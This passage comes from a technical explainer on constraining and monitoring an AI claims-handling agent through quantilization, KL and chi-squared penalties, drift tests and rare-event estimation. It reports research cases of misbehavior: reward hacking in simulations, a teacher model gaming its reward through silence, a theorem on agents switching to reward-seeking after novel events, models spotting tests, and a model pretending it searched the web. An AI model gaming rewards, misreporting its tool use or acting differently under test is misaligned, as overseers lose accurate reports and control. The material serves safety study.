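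The answer changes if hidden effects can also be very good. Examiners' phone calls to customers may upset some people but uncover a lot of fraud, and a score based on ratings would count neither effect. The agent might keep the calls that upset people and drop the ones that uncover fraud. If hidden gains and losses can both be arbitrarily large, only imitation has a guaranteed limit on its losses. *When to use quantilization* considers unlimited gains and losses the realistic assumption for a fully autonomous agent, because its actions can have complicated consequences far into the future. An agent that only settles claims may be closer to the case where quantilizers work well.

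### Penalizing divergence from the base policy

In practice, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score. They train the agent to maximize

E[r(a)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(a) is the reward for an action, E is the average over the agent's policy π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe this as the standard practice when training chatbots with human feedback. The policy that maximizes it is

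π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can take the logarithm of π*(a) and substitute it into KL(π ‖ π*). After rearranging, the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. The solution has the same form as Khalifa and colleagues' formula, with the reward in place of their features.

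For example, suppose the examiners would approve a certain kind of claim 70% of the time, and approval earns one point more than denial. The formula multiplies the odds of approval by exp(1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 86.4% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.998% |

When β is small, even a slight preference for one answer leads the agent to give it nearly every time. This may partly explain why chatbots vary their answers so little, since human raters often slightly prefer one acceptable answer to another.

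Unlike a quantilizer, this policy has no fixed limit on how much more likely an action can become. If offering cash earns ten points more than anything else and β is 1, the probability of a cash offer rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 69%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would keep it at or below 1%, however large the reward. A developer can replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, often called a budget and usually measured in *nats*, the unit based on natural logarithms. Under a budget of 10 nats, the agent can do something with certainty that the base policy would do once in about 22,000 tries.

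A limit on total variation would be much worse. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., October 2024) proves that an optimizing agent under such a limit makes an action more likely only if that action earns the highest possible reward. In the earlier example, a tolerance of 0.02 allowed 200 deleted files a month, and an optimizing agent would use that allowance for whatever earns the most reward. Limiting total variation is therefore a poor way to restrain an agent that is looking for exceptions, though total variation can still be a reasonable way to report how far an agent has moved.

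### When the base policy is only an imitation

The insurer has only a model trained to imitate its examiners, not their true policy. Cohen and colleagues show that this weakens the protection considerably. Training makes the model assign a reasonable probability to everything the examiners do, but doesn't reliably stop it from assigning some probability to things they would never do. If the examiners would never delete a claim file but the model does so 1% of the time, an agent that behaves exactly like the model has zero KL divergence from the model and infinite KL divergence from the examiners.

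Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what the examiners do and gives shorter programs more weight. For every program that predicts the examiners' behavior, another makes the same predictions until a simple event that has never happened before, such as the first claim in a new currency, and then switches to pursuing the highest reward. Both programs fit the past data equally well, so the imitator can't rule out the second one and can only give it less weight for being longer.

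If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. The agent can then adopt the reward-seeking behavior after the event at a total cost of about Δ bits of KL divergence. The theorem gives

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The first two terms are for the reward function U and the event E. The third is for a number that combines the reward level v the agent aims for with the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code that searches for a good policy. None of these terms depends on how long the agent acts after the event, so it pays once and can pursue reward from then on. If Δ were 100 bits, a limit that averaged 0.001 bits per claim would allow the switch within 100,000 claims, or ten months.

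More data hardly helps, because the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex extremely slowly as the records grow. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of training data.

Nobody can build this ideal imitator, and the argument assumes that getting nearly the maximum reward requires bad behavior. The researchers therefore tested part of it on a language model, Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher who earned a reward when a student's replies sounded positive. The original Mixtral served as both the student and the base policy. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

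With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a safe way to get it. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the base model gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher achieved mutual silence only part of the time. The researchers find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would go this way, so the agent had probably moved much further from human behavior than from the model of it. A second language model, used as a judge, preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat one in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat one in 84.7%.

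The agent was silent at least as often in longer conversations, even though the same total budget then allowed less divergence per token. The researchers conclude that developers should limit total divergence rather than divergence per token. Their experiment used few training runs and a model that is now old. It also doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because the silent policy was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

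As a remedy, they propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every explanation of the examiners' behavior that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those explanations assigns to it. The table shows this for a single claim.

| Explanation | Approve | Deny | Delete the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Second | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Third | 70% | 30% | 0% |
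| Lowest value | 70% | 19% | 0% |

The lowest values add up to 89%, and the imitator asks a human for help the remaining 11% of the time. If one of the three explanations is correct, none of the lowest values exceeds the examiners' true probability of taking that action. An agent that stays within a KL budget of the cautious imitator is then also within that budget of the real examiners, so it can't take an action they would never take, such as deleting the file.

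Cohen and colleagues proved this but couldn't test it, because nobody knew how to compute such an imitator efficiently. The proof also holds only if the imitator considers the correct explanation. The agent might ask for help with many claims at first, but it should ask less over time, since an earlier proof shows that the probability of asking eventually approaches zero. Comparing several separately trained models could approximate the method, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

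### Limiting where the agent ends up

The usual penalty compares the agent's actions with those of the base policy in each situation and averages the difference over time. Even with a perfect base policy, this comparison can miss how small differences accumulate. If examiners ask for another document half of the time at each stage of a claim, about 3% of customers receive five requests in a row. If the agent asks 60% of the time, nearly 8% do. The agent's decisions at each stage are similar to the examiners', but more than twice as many customers receive all five requests.

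Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing how often the agent and the base policy reach each situation and take each action there. They start from the observation that designers choose a score because it goes together with what they want under normal behavior. If r is the correlation between the score and the true goal under the base policy, then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [score improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

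Both improvements are in standard deviations under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the situations and actions that the agent produces diverge from those that the base policy produces. With a correlation of 0.8, a score improvement of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true goal improves by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, that minimum falls to −0.25, and the insurer can no longer be sure that the agent is an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that almost no limit on actions alone can provide such a guarantee.

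They tested the idea in simulations where they knew the true goal but trained the agent on a flawed score. In the traffic simulation, the score was average speed, and an agent without any limit blocked the on-ramps so cars already on the highway could go faster. In the other simulations, the agent set lockdown levels in a pandemic without counting their political downsides, gave insulin to diabetes patients while trying to save money on it, or watered tomatoes but could earn points by standing in a sprinkler that made every plant look wet. The table shows how well each agent achieved the true goal, and higher numbers are better.

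| Simulation | Base policy | No limit | KL on actions | KL on situations and actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a limit on how far they could depart from the base policy, all the agents did worse than that policy. Limiting situations and actions together gave better results than limiting actions alone in all four simulations, though only slightly in traffic. Limiting actions alone is less effective because small changes can add up. For example, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than usual each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose gradually leaves the healthy range. Limiting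 situations alone worked well in three simulations but did worse than limiting actions alone in traffic.

The χ² divergence did better than KL because it penalizes unusual behavior more heavily. If the agent reaches a situation 100 times as often as the base policy, the penalty is based on roughly 100 under χ² but on the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, under KL. In a fifth test, with a chatbot, χ² also did slightly better, at 16.94 compared with 16.81 for KL and 16.37 for the base policy. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations in that test, because the task ends after the chatbot's first response. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between them to matter more for agents that hold long conversations and use tools.

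Their method is harder to apply because nobody can calculate directly how often an agent will reach each situation. Instead, they trained a second network to tell the agent's behavior from the base policy's and used its output as an estimate. The table also gives results for the best penalty strength in each simulation. A real insurer can't measure the true goal as easily, and would have to estimate the correlation from a sample of carefully reviewed claims.

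### What staying close guarantees

An agent that stays close to a base policy is unlikely to do things that the base policy almost never does, provided the developer measures closeness suitably and the base policy isn't a poor imitation. This protects best against rare, disastrous actions and does little about common mistakes. In the earlier example, examiners wrongly denied 80 of the 800 complex claims from one district, or 10%. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's bound on that error rate is 100%, which is no protection. An agent that copied the examiners perfectly would keep the rate at 10%.

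A limit on the average divergence also lets the agent choose where it departs from the examiners. If the limit is an average of 0.05 nats per claim, the agent could follow them exactly on 99% of claims and diverge by 5 nats on each of the others. On those claims, it could always take an action that examiners would take in only one of 148 such claims. It could treat 100 customers a month this way and stay within the limit.

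Staying close can also prevent good changes. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could keep a very capable agent from reaching its full potential. If the insurer's examiners have never compared claims with one another to look for fraud, an agent under a strict KL limit can't start doing so, even if it would uncover a lot of fraud.

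## Checking whether an agent matches its target

An agent trained to match a distribution, or to stay near one, may not do so in use. To check, the insurer has to choose what to count and over what window of decisions, compute a divergence between the observed shares and the target, and compare it with the tolerance.

### What to count and for how long

Approvals and denials are easy to count because the claims system records them. Other behavior, such as rudeness, has to be identified before it can be counted. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in OpenAI's ChatGPT, such as deceiving the user about tool use. A second language model labeled each reply, so the measured rates depend on that model's accuracy. If a labeling model wrongly flags 1% of polite letters as rude, an agent that is never rude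 will have a measured rudeness rate of 1%.

Counting decisions also leaves out the reasons for them. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) describe an agent that steadily approves 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change, possibly to ones an applicant could exploit. They propose that banks keep the usual tests of an agent's decisions and add a monitor that compares the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. They concede that written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how a model reached its answer.

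A longer window makes the measured rates less noisy but slower to show a change. Rath used windows of 50 interactions, and Narayanan and Nagaraj used 100, while the insurer handles 10,000 claims a month. If its agent's approval rate falls from 75% to 70% after the 20th day of a 30-day month, the rate for the whole month is 73.3%, which is still within the tolerance of two points.

The insurer could get results sooner by giving the agent invented claims, but models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. When they had the model write new replies in real conversations, the share classified as tests was much closer to the 5.4%. So replaying real claims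 is probably a better test than inventing them.

### Computing the divergence

Let p(a) be the target share of decision a, and q(a) the agent's share. The three divergences introduced earlier are

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₐ q(a) ln(q(a) / p(a))

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

TV is total variation, JS is Jensen-Shannon divergence, and m(a) is the average of p(a) and q(a). For a target of 75% approvals and an agent that approves 70%, total variation is 0.05, as before. The KL divergence from the agent to the target is

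0.70 ln(0.70 / 0.75) + 0.30 ln(0.30 / 0.25) = −0.0483 + 0.0547 = 0.0064

For Jensen-Shannon divergence, m is 72.5% approvals and 27.5% denials, and the result is 0.0016.

The table compares this change with a change in a much rarer behavior, paying a claim into the wrong bank account. The target allows this once in 100,000 claims, and the agent does it once in 1,000.

| Measure | Approvals fall from 75% to 70% | Wrong-account payments rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
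|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| KL(agent ‖ target) | 0.0064 | 0.0036 |
| KL(target ‖ agent) | 0.0062 | 0.0009 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes (Canonne, 2020, *A Survey on Distribution Testing*). If it is 0.02, the share of any group of the counted decisions is within two percentage points of its target.

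KL(agent ‖ target) measures how quickly evidence against the target accumulates. At 0.0064 nats per decision, 500 decisions provide about 3.2 nats, so the record is typically about 25 times as likely under the agent's 70% approval rate as under the target's 75%. The wrong-account payments provide more than half as much evidence per claim as the difference in approval rates, although they affect far fewer customers.

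KL(target ‖ agent) is infinite if the target includes a decision that never appears in the agent's record, which can easily happen by chance in a short window. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by limiting how much any single response can add to the total. Williams and colleagues instead estimate the rate of K events in N trials as (K + ½) / (N + 1), so an action that never occurred in 500 decisions has an estimated rate of about 0.1% instead of zero.

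### How many decisions a test needs

The insurer can find the share of last month's claims that the agent approved by counting, with no sampling error. It needs statistics to infer whether the agent tends to approve 75% of such claims, and so whether to expect the same rate next month.

The standard error of an approval rate p measured over n independent decisions is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 75%, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points for 100 decisions, 1.9 for 500 and 0.43 for 10,000. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice as large.

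Suppose the insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 70% and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. It needs about 480 decisions to tell 70% from 75%. But if every rate down to 73% is acceptable, it has to tell 70% from 73%, which takes nearly 1,400 decisions.

Tests with many categories need more data. The known result, which Canonne's survey presents, is that checking whether a distribution over k categories equals a given target or differs from it by more than ε in total variation takes on the order of

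√k / ε²

decisions. A test of this size gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, and no test can do substantially better for every target. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the cost grows but not the exact number of decisions.

The square root comes from the birthday paradox. Suppose the target spreads decisions evenly over 10,000 categories, but the agent uses only half of them and we don't know which half. The total variation distance is 0.5, yet the first few dozen decisions will probably all fall into different categories whether or not the agent matches the target. We can detect the difference only once categories start to repeat, after roughly 100 decisions.

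A tolerance makes the problem harder, because finding a deviation is no longer enough to fail the agent and the test has to measure how large the deviation is. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out the cost of accepting any distance up to ε₁ and rejecting any distance of at least ε₂. Up to a logarithmic factor, it is

√k / ε₂² + (k / log k) · max(ρ, ρ²), where ρ = ε₁ / ε₂²

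Distance here is the sum of the absolute differences, which is twthe total variation. With no tolerance, the second term disappears. With a tolerance of half the distance the test must detect, that term eventually dominates and grows almost in proportion to k. Going from 100 categories to 10,000 multiplies the number of samples needed by 10 with no tolerance, but by about 50 with that tolerance.

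Conditional targets have the same problem. The table divides the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims into equally common kinds, with an assumed approval rate of 75% for each.

| Kinds of claim | Claims of each kind per month | Margin of error for each rate | Time to reach a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.8 points | 5 days |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.9 points | 27 days |
| 50 | 200 | 6 points | 9 months |
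| 500 | 20 | 19 points | 7.5 years |

A single test of all the kinds of claims together needs fewer claims than measuring each rate separately. But it can only show that the agent deviates somewhere, and the insurer then needs more data to find out which claims are affected.

### Setting the tolerance

An agent that matches its target perfectly will still show some divergence in any finite sample. If it has 100 equally common actions, the total variation distance from the target after 500 decisions will average about 0.17. Even with only two possible decisions and a target of 75% for one of them, more than half of all 100-claim windows will fall outside 73% to 77% by chance.

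The insurer therefore needs an alarm threshold that allows for chance. Rath's simulation raises an alarm when a stability score stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row, and uses the same cutoff for every workflow. Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate the threshold from the agent's own records. They require a baseline of at least 500 samples for the agents that could do the most damage, and 200 or 50 for less risky agents. A human has to review at least 10% of the samples for the most dangerous group. An approval rate estimated from Rath's baseline of 20 interactions would have a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

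Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor converts each piece of written reasoning into a list of 128 numbers and averages these lists over the 500 baseline samples. It then does the same for the latest 100 runs and measures the angle between the two averages. One way to estimate how large this angle can get by chance is to repeatedly split the baseline samples into two halves and compare them. They call this approach common in drift detection, but found that it flagged about 90% of agents that had not changed, when the intended rate was 5%.

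The cause is a mismatch in sample size. The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, which is 0.008 for two halves of 250 but 0.012 for a baseline of 500 and a window of 100. The distances in actual use are therefore larger than those used to set the threshold. With 128 numbers, chance variations largely average out, so nearly every unchanged agent ends up at about the same distance, just above the threshold. The 90% figure doesn't carry over to approval rates, where the same mistake would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 11%.

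Their solution is a *matched bootstrap*. The insurer draws 500 samples at random from the baseline, with replacement, and separately draws another 100. It computes the distance between the two groups, repeats this 1,000 times, and sets the threshold at the distance that only 5% of the repetitions exceed. The same procedure works for approval rates or any other divergence.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the method in a simulation of 17 agents that used artificial vectors and no language model. The monitor passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven altered ones. However, the altered agents scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would catch small changes. The bootstrap also assumes that ordinary runs resemble random draws from the baseline, and Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that real agents may vary more than this. Williams and colleagues'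 findings from OpenAI's data support this concern. For the median kind of misbehavior, they found more variation within one model's deployment than between successive models, though updates to the models' instructions may explain part of it.

A threshold set this way controls false alarms but doesn't show how much deviation is acceptable. With a million claims, the insurer could detect a change of 0.1 percentage points in the approval rate, which might not matter, while with 100 claims it could miss a change of five points, which would affect 500 customers a month. The insurer has to base the tolerance on the harm done by wrong decisions, then choose a window long enough to measure a deviation of that size.

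### Testing every window

A 5% false alarm rate applies to each window. If the insurer divides a month into 100 windows of 100 claims, an unchanged agent will trigger about five false alarms, and the chance of a month without any is 0.6%. Testing 50 conditional targets once a month would cause two or three false alarms.

The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 100 windows gets a false alarm rate of 0.05%. The alarm then goes off only if a window's approval rate differs from the target by about 15 points or more. If the agent's approval rate had fallen to 70%, a window would trigger the alarm only about 1% of the time. One test on all 10,000 claims is much more likely to catch a steady change of this size, but the insurer has to wait until the end of the month to run it.

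Requiring several alarms in a row, as Rath does, also reduces false alarms. It helps less when the windows overlap, because the same unlucky run of claims can then trigger more than one alarm.

Narayanan and Nagaraj accept some false alarms and make them easy to handle. If the distance is between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold, a person reviews a sample of the agent's recent reasoning while it keeps working. The system suspends the agent if the distance is larger or if the review misses its deadline, which is two days for the riskiest agents. For the insurer, noticing a real change early may be worth five short reviews a month.

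### Rare harm

Suppose the agent pays 10 of 10,000 claims into the wrong account. If these payments have their own category with a target of zero, total variation rises by 0.001, which is less than a quarter of the standard error of the approval rate (0.0043 for 10,000 claims). If the insurer counts them as ordinary approvals, total variation doesn't change. But anyone who counted these payments separately would clearly see the problem, since the target in the earlier table allows one in ten months.

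The insurer should therefore count serious errors separately. Even a perfect record leaves uncertainty, which statisticians estimate with the *rule of three*. If an event has probability r in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so after n trials without the event, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n.

After 10,000 claims without a wrong-account payment, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. If a baseline of 500 samples contains no such payments, there could still be as many as 60 a month. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the insurer would need three million claims without one, which would take 25 years.

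Williams and colleagues replayed conversations with an earlier model to predict such rates before releasing a new one. Their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured in use. Their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

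Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They were more useful for the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than that assumption in eight. The simulation still misses any behavior that doesn't appear in its sample. The researchers put the lowest rate at which they could detect a new behavior at about 0.003%, which is also what the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million.

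Other methods make the rare event more common and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much a single try can miss. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. To avoid so many tries, they altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They then estimated the original model's rate as

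(1/n) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · A(xᵢ) / S(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and A and S are the probabilities of the answer under the original and the altered model. The method is called *importance sampling*. Suppose an agent deletes a file once in 10,000 runs and the altered version does so once in 10. In 500 runs, the altered version deletes about 50 files. If each deletion is 1,000 times as likely under the altered version as under the original, it counts as 0.001 of a deletion, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In 500 runs, the original agent would probably delete no files.

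Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an insurer using a commercial model usually doesn't have. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is weak evidence of the rate for similar requests.

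The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. Xun and colleagues tested this with a small model and simple behaviors, such as using a profane word, that occurred once in every 10 to 100,000 responses. They had a billion responses to compare against. None of the methods they tested matched the original model's behavior faithfully while using little compute. Prompting and altering activations stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs, and training on real examples needed about a million to match them.

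In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long responses, with a method that needs only a model's answers. They started with 1,000 prompts, kept the 10% with the longest responses, generated variations whose responses also met that length cutoff, and repeated the process. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cutoff rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118, and about a third of the last group exceeded 20,000. From 3,700 evaluations, they estimated the probability of a response over 20,000 tokens as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000.

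This works because response length varies by degree. A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a file is deleted, has no intermediate values to guide the search. The prompts were also artificial strings of word fragments, and changing how the researchers generated them changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore caution that their figures do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

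Another approach is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) samples many answers to each query and records the share that show a given behavior. The 99th percentile of these shares is roughly the highest share to expect among 100 queries, and the 99.99th percentile is roughly the highest among 10,000. The method measures how the highest shares grow with the number of queries and uses the trend to predict the risk after release. Any such forecast assumes the trend continues beyond the queries tested.

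At even lower rates, estimates can be far too low or far too high. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied very small models and events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the event often found none and estimated its probability as zero. A method that used the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was often more accurate, but they suggest that an overestimate may be preferable when missing a catastrophe is far worse than a false alarm.

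### What a passed test shows

An agent can pass just because the test had too little data to detect a problem. Suppose the target is to approve 75% of claims, but the agent actually approves 70%. In a test on 100 claims with a 5% false alarm rate, it would pass almost four times in five. Someone who wants the agent to pass therefore has a reason to keep the sample small.

The insurer can remove this incentive by requiring evidence that the agent conforms. The agent then passes only if the whole range within the margin of error of its measured rate lies between 73% and 77%. With 10,000 claims, the measured rate has to be between about 73.9% and 76.1%. With fewer than about 1,800 claims, the margin is wider than the tolerance and no agent can pass, so the insurer should treat the test as inconclusive.

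A pass on these terms is good evidence that the agent tends to approve between 73% and 77% of claims like the ones in the sample. It isn't evidence about decisions the insurer didn't count separately. Finding no serious errors in n claims shows only that their rate is probably below about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

The result also becomes less reliable when the claims differ from those in the sample. Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ChatGPT conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, although the models and graders were the same.

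## When the right distribution changes

An agent can also fail a test because the target is out of date. Suppose the insurer's agent approved 75% of claims last year and approves 65% now. The fall has three possible causes:

- The case mix has changed. After a wet winter, more customers claim for water damage, and a larger share of those claims deserve a denial. The agent treats each kind of claim as it always did.
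- The right answer has changed for the same case. A court ruling may let insurers exclude damage they used to cover, so a claim that deserved approval in June deserves a denial in July.
- The agent has changed. The vendor may have updated the model, or someone at the insurer may have edited its instructions.

If the case mix changes, the insurer needs a new overall target, but the conditional targets stay the same. After a court ruling, it needs new conditional targets. If an update is faulty, it needs to repair the agent and keep every target. An insurer that mistakes one cause for another may retrain an agent that was right, or adopt a faulty agent's behavior as the new target.

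### Splitting a change in the approval rate

Arithmetic can separate the effect of the case mix from the rest. Let P and π be the case mix and the policy in an earlier period, and P′ and π′ those in a later one. The overall share of decision a changes by

q′(a) − q(a) = Σₓ P′(x) π′(a | x) − Σₓ P(x) π(a | x)

Now we subtract and add Σₓ P′(x) π(a | x), which is the share the old policy would have produced on the new cases. The change then splits into two sums:

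q′(a) − q(a) = Σₓ [P′(x) − P(x)] π(a | x) + Σₓ P′(x) [π′(a | x) − π(a | x)]

The left sum is the case-mix part, in which only the frequency of each case changes, and the right sum is the policy part, in which only the agent's treatment of each case changes.

Suppose complex claims rise from 20% to 40% of the total, and the agent now approves 25% of them instead of 35%. It still approves 85% of simple claims. The overall rate falls from 75% to 61%, and the two parts are

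case mix: (0.60 − 0.80) × 0.85 + (0.40 − 0.20) × 0.35 = −0.10

policy: 0.40 × (0.25 − 0.35) = −0.04

Of the 14 points, 10 come from the claims and 4 from the agent. This split depends somewhat on the middle term. If we use the new policy on the old cases instead, 12 points come from the claims and 2 from the agent, because the agent's extra strictness matters more when there are more complex claims. The first split suits an insurer better because it measures the change in policy on the claims the agent actually decided.

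The accuracy of the split depends on how well claims are sorted into kinds. If complex claims now include more burst pipes in empty houses, the agent may approve fewer complex claims while treating each one as before, and the formula will count this as a change in policy. Finer categories help but make the rates noisier. The insurer also needs someone other than the agent to sort the claims, because an agent that began to label simple claims as complex would make the case mix appear to change.

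### More complex claims, then a new law

Suppose complex claims double while the agent's policy stays exactly right. Then suppose a new law requires insurers to cover more kinds of water damage, which raises the right approval rate for complex claims from 35% to 50%.

| Situation | Valid simple claims | Valid complex claims | Right approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% complex claims | 6,800 of 8,000 | 700 of 2,000 | 75% |
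| 40% complex claims | 5,100 of 6,000 | 1,400 of 4,000 | 65% |
| 40% complex claims, new law | 5,100 of 6,000 | 2,000 of 4,000 | 71% |

When complex claims double, only 6,500 of the month's claims are valid. An agent that has to approve 75% must therefore approve at least 1,000 invalid claims. Even at 73%, the lowest rate the tolerance allows, it must approve at least 800. The conditional target of 85% and 35% avoids this, because an agent that meets it will approve 65% overall without anyone revising the target.

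The conditional target fails once the law changes. Correcting for case mix changes the weight of each kind of claim but keeps its old approval rate, so the corrected overall target is still 65%. An agent that meets the 35% target for complex claims must deny at least 600 valid ones a month. The original 75% target now happens to be closer to the right rate than the corrected 65%.

The split doesn't reveal the problem either. If the agent ignores the new law, its policy part is zero and nothing seems wrong. If it follows the law, its policy part is 0.40 × 0.15, or 6 points, and to the insurer the agent seems to have suddenly become more generous.

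### Why the decisions alone cannot settle the cause

Imagine two insurers whose agents both approve 35% of complex claims until the end of June and 50% from July. At one, the new law took effect on July 1. The other is in a country where the law stayed the same, but its agent has overlooked signs of fraud since the vendor updated the model in July. The two companies' records show the same decisions on the same numbers and kinds of claims. Any statistic computed from them is therefore the same for both companies, so a test that passes the agent following the law also passes the agent missing fraud. Collecting more decisions or choosing a better divergence wouldn't help, because the records would still match.

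The insurer needs evidence from outside the record of decisions, and a different kind for each cause. To check the case mix, it can count claims as they arrive and compare the count with weather reports or the number of policies it has sold. To check whether the agent has changed, it can keep a fixed set of old claims and have the agent decide them again every month. If the agent approved 35% of the stored complex claims in June and approves 50% of the same ones in July, the difference didn't come from a change in the claims.

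Replaying old claims shows that an agent has changed but not whether it should have. To find that out, the insurer has to check the law and its policy wording, and have examiners decide a sample of recent claims without seeing the agent's answers. A sample of 400 complex claims gives a margin of error of about five points, small enough to tell whether the right rate is 50% or 35%. The examiners need to know about the new law, or they will reproduce the old rate.

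### Fixed and moving baselines

A monitor can compare the agent with a *fixed baseline*, such as its decisions in January, or with a *moving baseline*, such as its decisions last month. A moving baseline adapts to new conditions automatically, but it also incorporates the agent's own faults.

Suppose the insurer allows the approval rate to change by up to one percentage point from month to month, and the agent's rate falls by 0.5 points every month. Ignoring chance variation, the agent passes every monthly comparison. After a year it approves 69% of claims instead of 75%, or 600 fewer a month, and after five years it approves 45%. An agent's rate can move by n times the tolerance in n months without failing a comparison. A fixed baseline with the same tolerance would raise an alarm in the third month, when the total fall reaches 1.5 points. The detector in Fernandez's simulation that compared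 an agent with its own history had the same weakness.

The table compares three kinds of monitor, each with a tolerance of one point.

| Monitor | Complex claims double | New law | Agent drifts by 0.5 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed overall target | Alarm, though the agent is right | Alarm if the agent follows the law, none if it ignores it | Alarm in the third month |
| Fixed conditional targets | No alarm | Alarm if the agent follows the law, none if it ignores it | Alarm within a few months |
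| Moving overall baseline | One alarm | One alarm if the agent follows the law, none if it ignores it | No alarm |

None of the three handles the new law properly. They give no warning if the agent keeps applying the old law, which is when customers lose money they are owed.

The insurer can instead keep the baseline fixed until a named reviewer approves a new one and records the reason. This works only if the reviewer sees more than the agent's recent figures. If the reviewer approves a fall of 0.5 points every month because each fall looks harmless, the baseline drifts just as it would if it updated automatically. The reviewer should compare each proposed baseline with the original as well as the latest one, and ask for evidence that the claims or the law have changed.

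Review also takes time, and the harm from waiting depends on how the insurer uses the target. If the target is only an alarm, the agent can follow the new law while the manager reads the files. But if the agent has to match the target, the insurer denies at least 600 valid claims for every month the review takes.

### England's 2020 exam grades

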